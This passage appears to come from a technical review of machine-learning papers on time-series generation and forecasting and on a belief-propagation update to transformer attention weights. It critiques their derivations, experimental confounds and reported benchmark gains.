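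Xiong and colleagues built a model that generates artificial time series to match a description. It starts from noise and removes it gradually, and the description determines the potentials used in each step. Across ten datasets and six measures, the model had an average rank of 2.78 among 11 methods, while the next best had 3.85. It ranked first in 24 of the 60 comparisons.

This is the paper's strongest result, and it shows that generating weight matrices from a condition can work well. Ordinary neural networks can use the same technique, called a hypernetwork, without a factor graph. The competing methods also differ in many other ways. Isolating the contribution of the probabilistic structure would require a comparison with an ordinary transformer whose weights are generated in the same way.

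To address the third question, the model predicts one patch, updates its hidden label with a single mean-field step, and uses the updated label to predict the next patch. During training, a second pass with access to the true future supplies target beliefs. Because this pass uses a causal mask, its beliefs are not posteriors given the whole series.

In each of the 12 tests, the forecasts had 2.8% to 15.4% lower error than whichever of three older step-by-step methods did best. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that methods that predict the whole forecast period at once are substantially more accurate. The comparison doesn't show whether the mean-field step matters, because the new model also differs from the older ones in its architecture and training targets.

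### One step of belief propagation on attention weights

*Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* makes a smaller change. It leaves the transformer as it is but revises each attention matrix with the belief-propagation step described earlier, whose factor favours different selections when $\lambda$ is positive and so spreads attention out. The full update multiplies the messages from all other tokens:

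$$A'_{jk}\propto A_{jk}\prod_{i\neq j}\big[A_{ik}+e^\lambda(1-A_{ik})\big].$$

Dividing every bracket by $e^\lambda$ changes nothing after normalisation. For small $\lambda$, the result is approximately

$$A'_{jk}\propto A_{jk}\exp\Big(-(1-e^{-\lambda})\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ik}\Big).$$

The step penalises each position according to the total attention it receives from other tokens. The paper presents the step as a way to include indirect links, from $j$ through $i$ to $k$. But the formula contains no product of the form $A_{ji}A_{ik}$, unlike Singh and Buckley's two-hop attention.

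A single step can also be far from the exact marginals of its own model. Suppose a sequence has 101 tokens. The first attends only to itself, and each of the others gives half its weight to the first token and half to itself. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value used for the smallest model, one step reduces the weight on the first token from 0.5 to 0.00007, while the exact marginal is about 0.10. The step overshoots because it shifts every token's weight away from the first token at once, without accounting for the shifts in the others. Trained heads can adapt to this, so the overshoot need not harm predictions.

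The experiments used BERT-style encoders with 11, 29 and 41 million parameters, trained from scratch with and without the step. The table gives percent accuracy on GLUE (a group of language tasks), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and two reading tests.

| Task | 11 million | 29 million | 41 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 53.4 → 54.7 | 54.0 → 57.6 | 69.3 → 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 28.1 → 29.6 | 30.3 → 30.8 | 33.3 → 33.7 |
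| RACE-Middle | 28.5 → 29.5 | 29.4 → 31.3 | 31.3 → 33.8 |
| SQuAD | 19.2 → 24.1 | 30.1 → 29.7 | 49.1 → 50.4 |

Most of the gains are one or two points, and all come from a single random seed. HellaSwag and RACE offer four answers per question, so guessing would score 25%. For the 29-million-parameter model, the paper's detailed GLUE results average 56.6 without the step and 58.0 with it, which would reduce the largest GLUE gain from 3.6 points to 1.4.

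The paper also reports better results for the step than for two other methods that keep attention from becoming too concentrated. On SQuAD, the step scored 29.7% and the alternatives 26.8% and 26.2%, but the unmodified model scored 30.1%. On QNLI, a GLUE task about whether a sentence answers a question, the step and the unmodified model scored almost the same, at 71.6% and 71.7%. The step also made the three encoders 41% to 64% slower to run.

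In decoders, the step reduced perplexity from 67.5 to 6.8 for the largest model, but RACE accuracy rose only from 20.0% to 21.1%. This mismatch is a reason to check that no information from later tokens reaches the prediction. The total attention a position receives depends on later tokens unless the update excludes their rows. According to the paper, the model blocks messages from those tokens.

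Two variants test the factor itself. The first reverses its preference, so that tokens favour the same position. This lowered RACE accuracy for all three encoders, to 23.3%, 28.8% and 25.3%, so the factor's direction matters, as expected from the graph. The second drops the factor and computes new weights from the similarity between attention rows. It scored 29.9%, 31.5% and 33.2% on RACE, about the same as the belief-propagation step, so the gains on this task do not depend on the factor.
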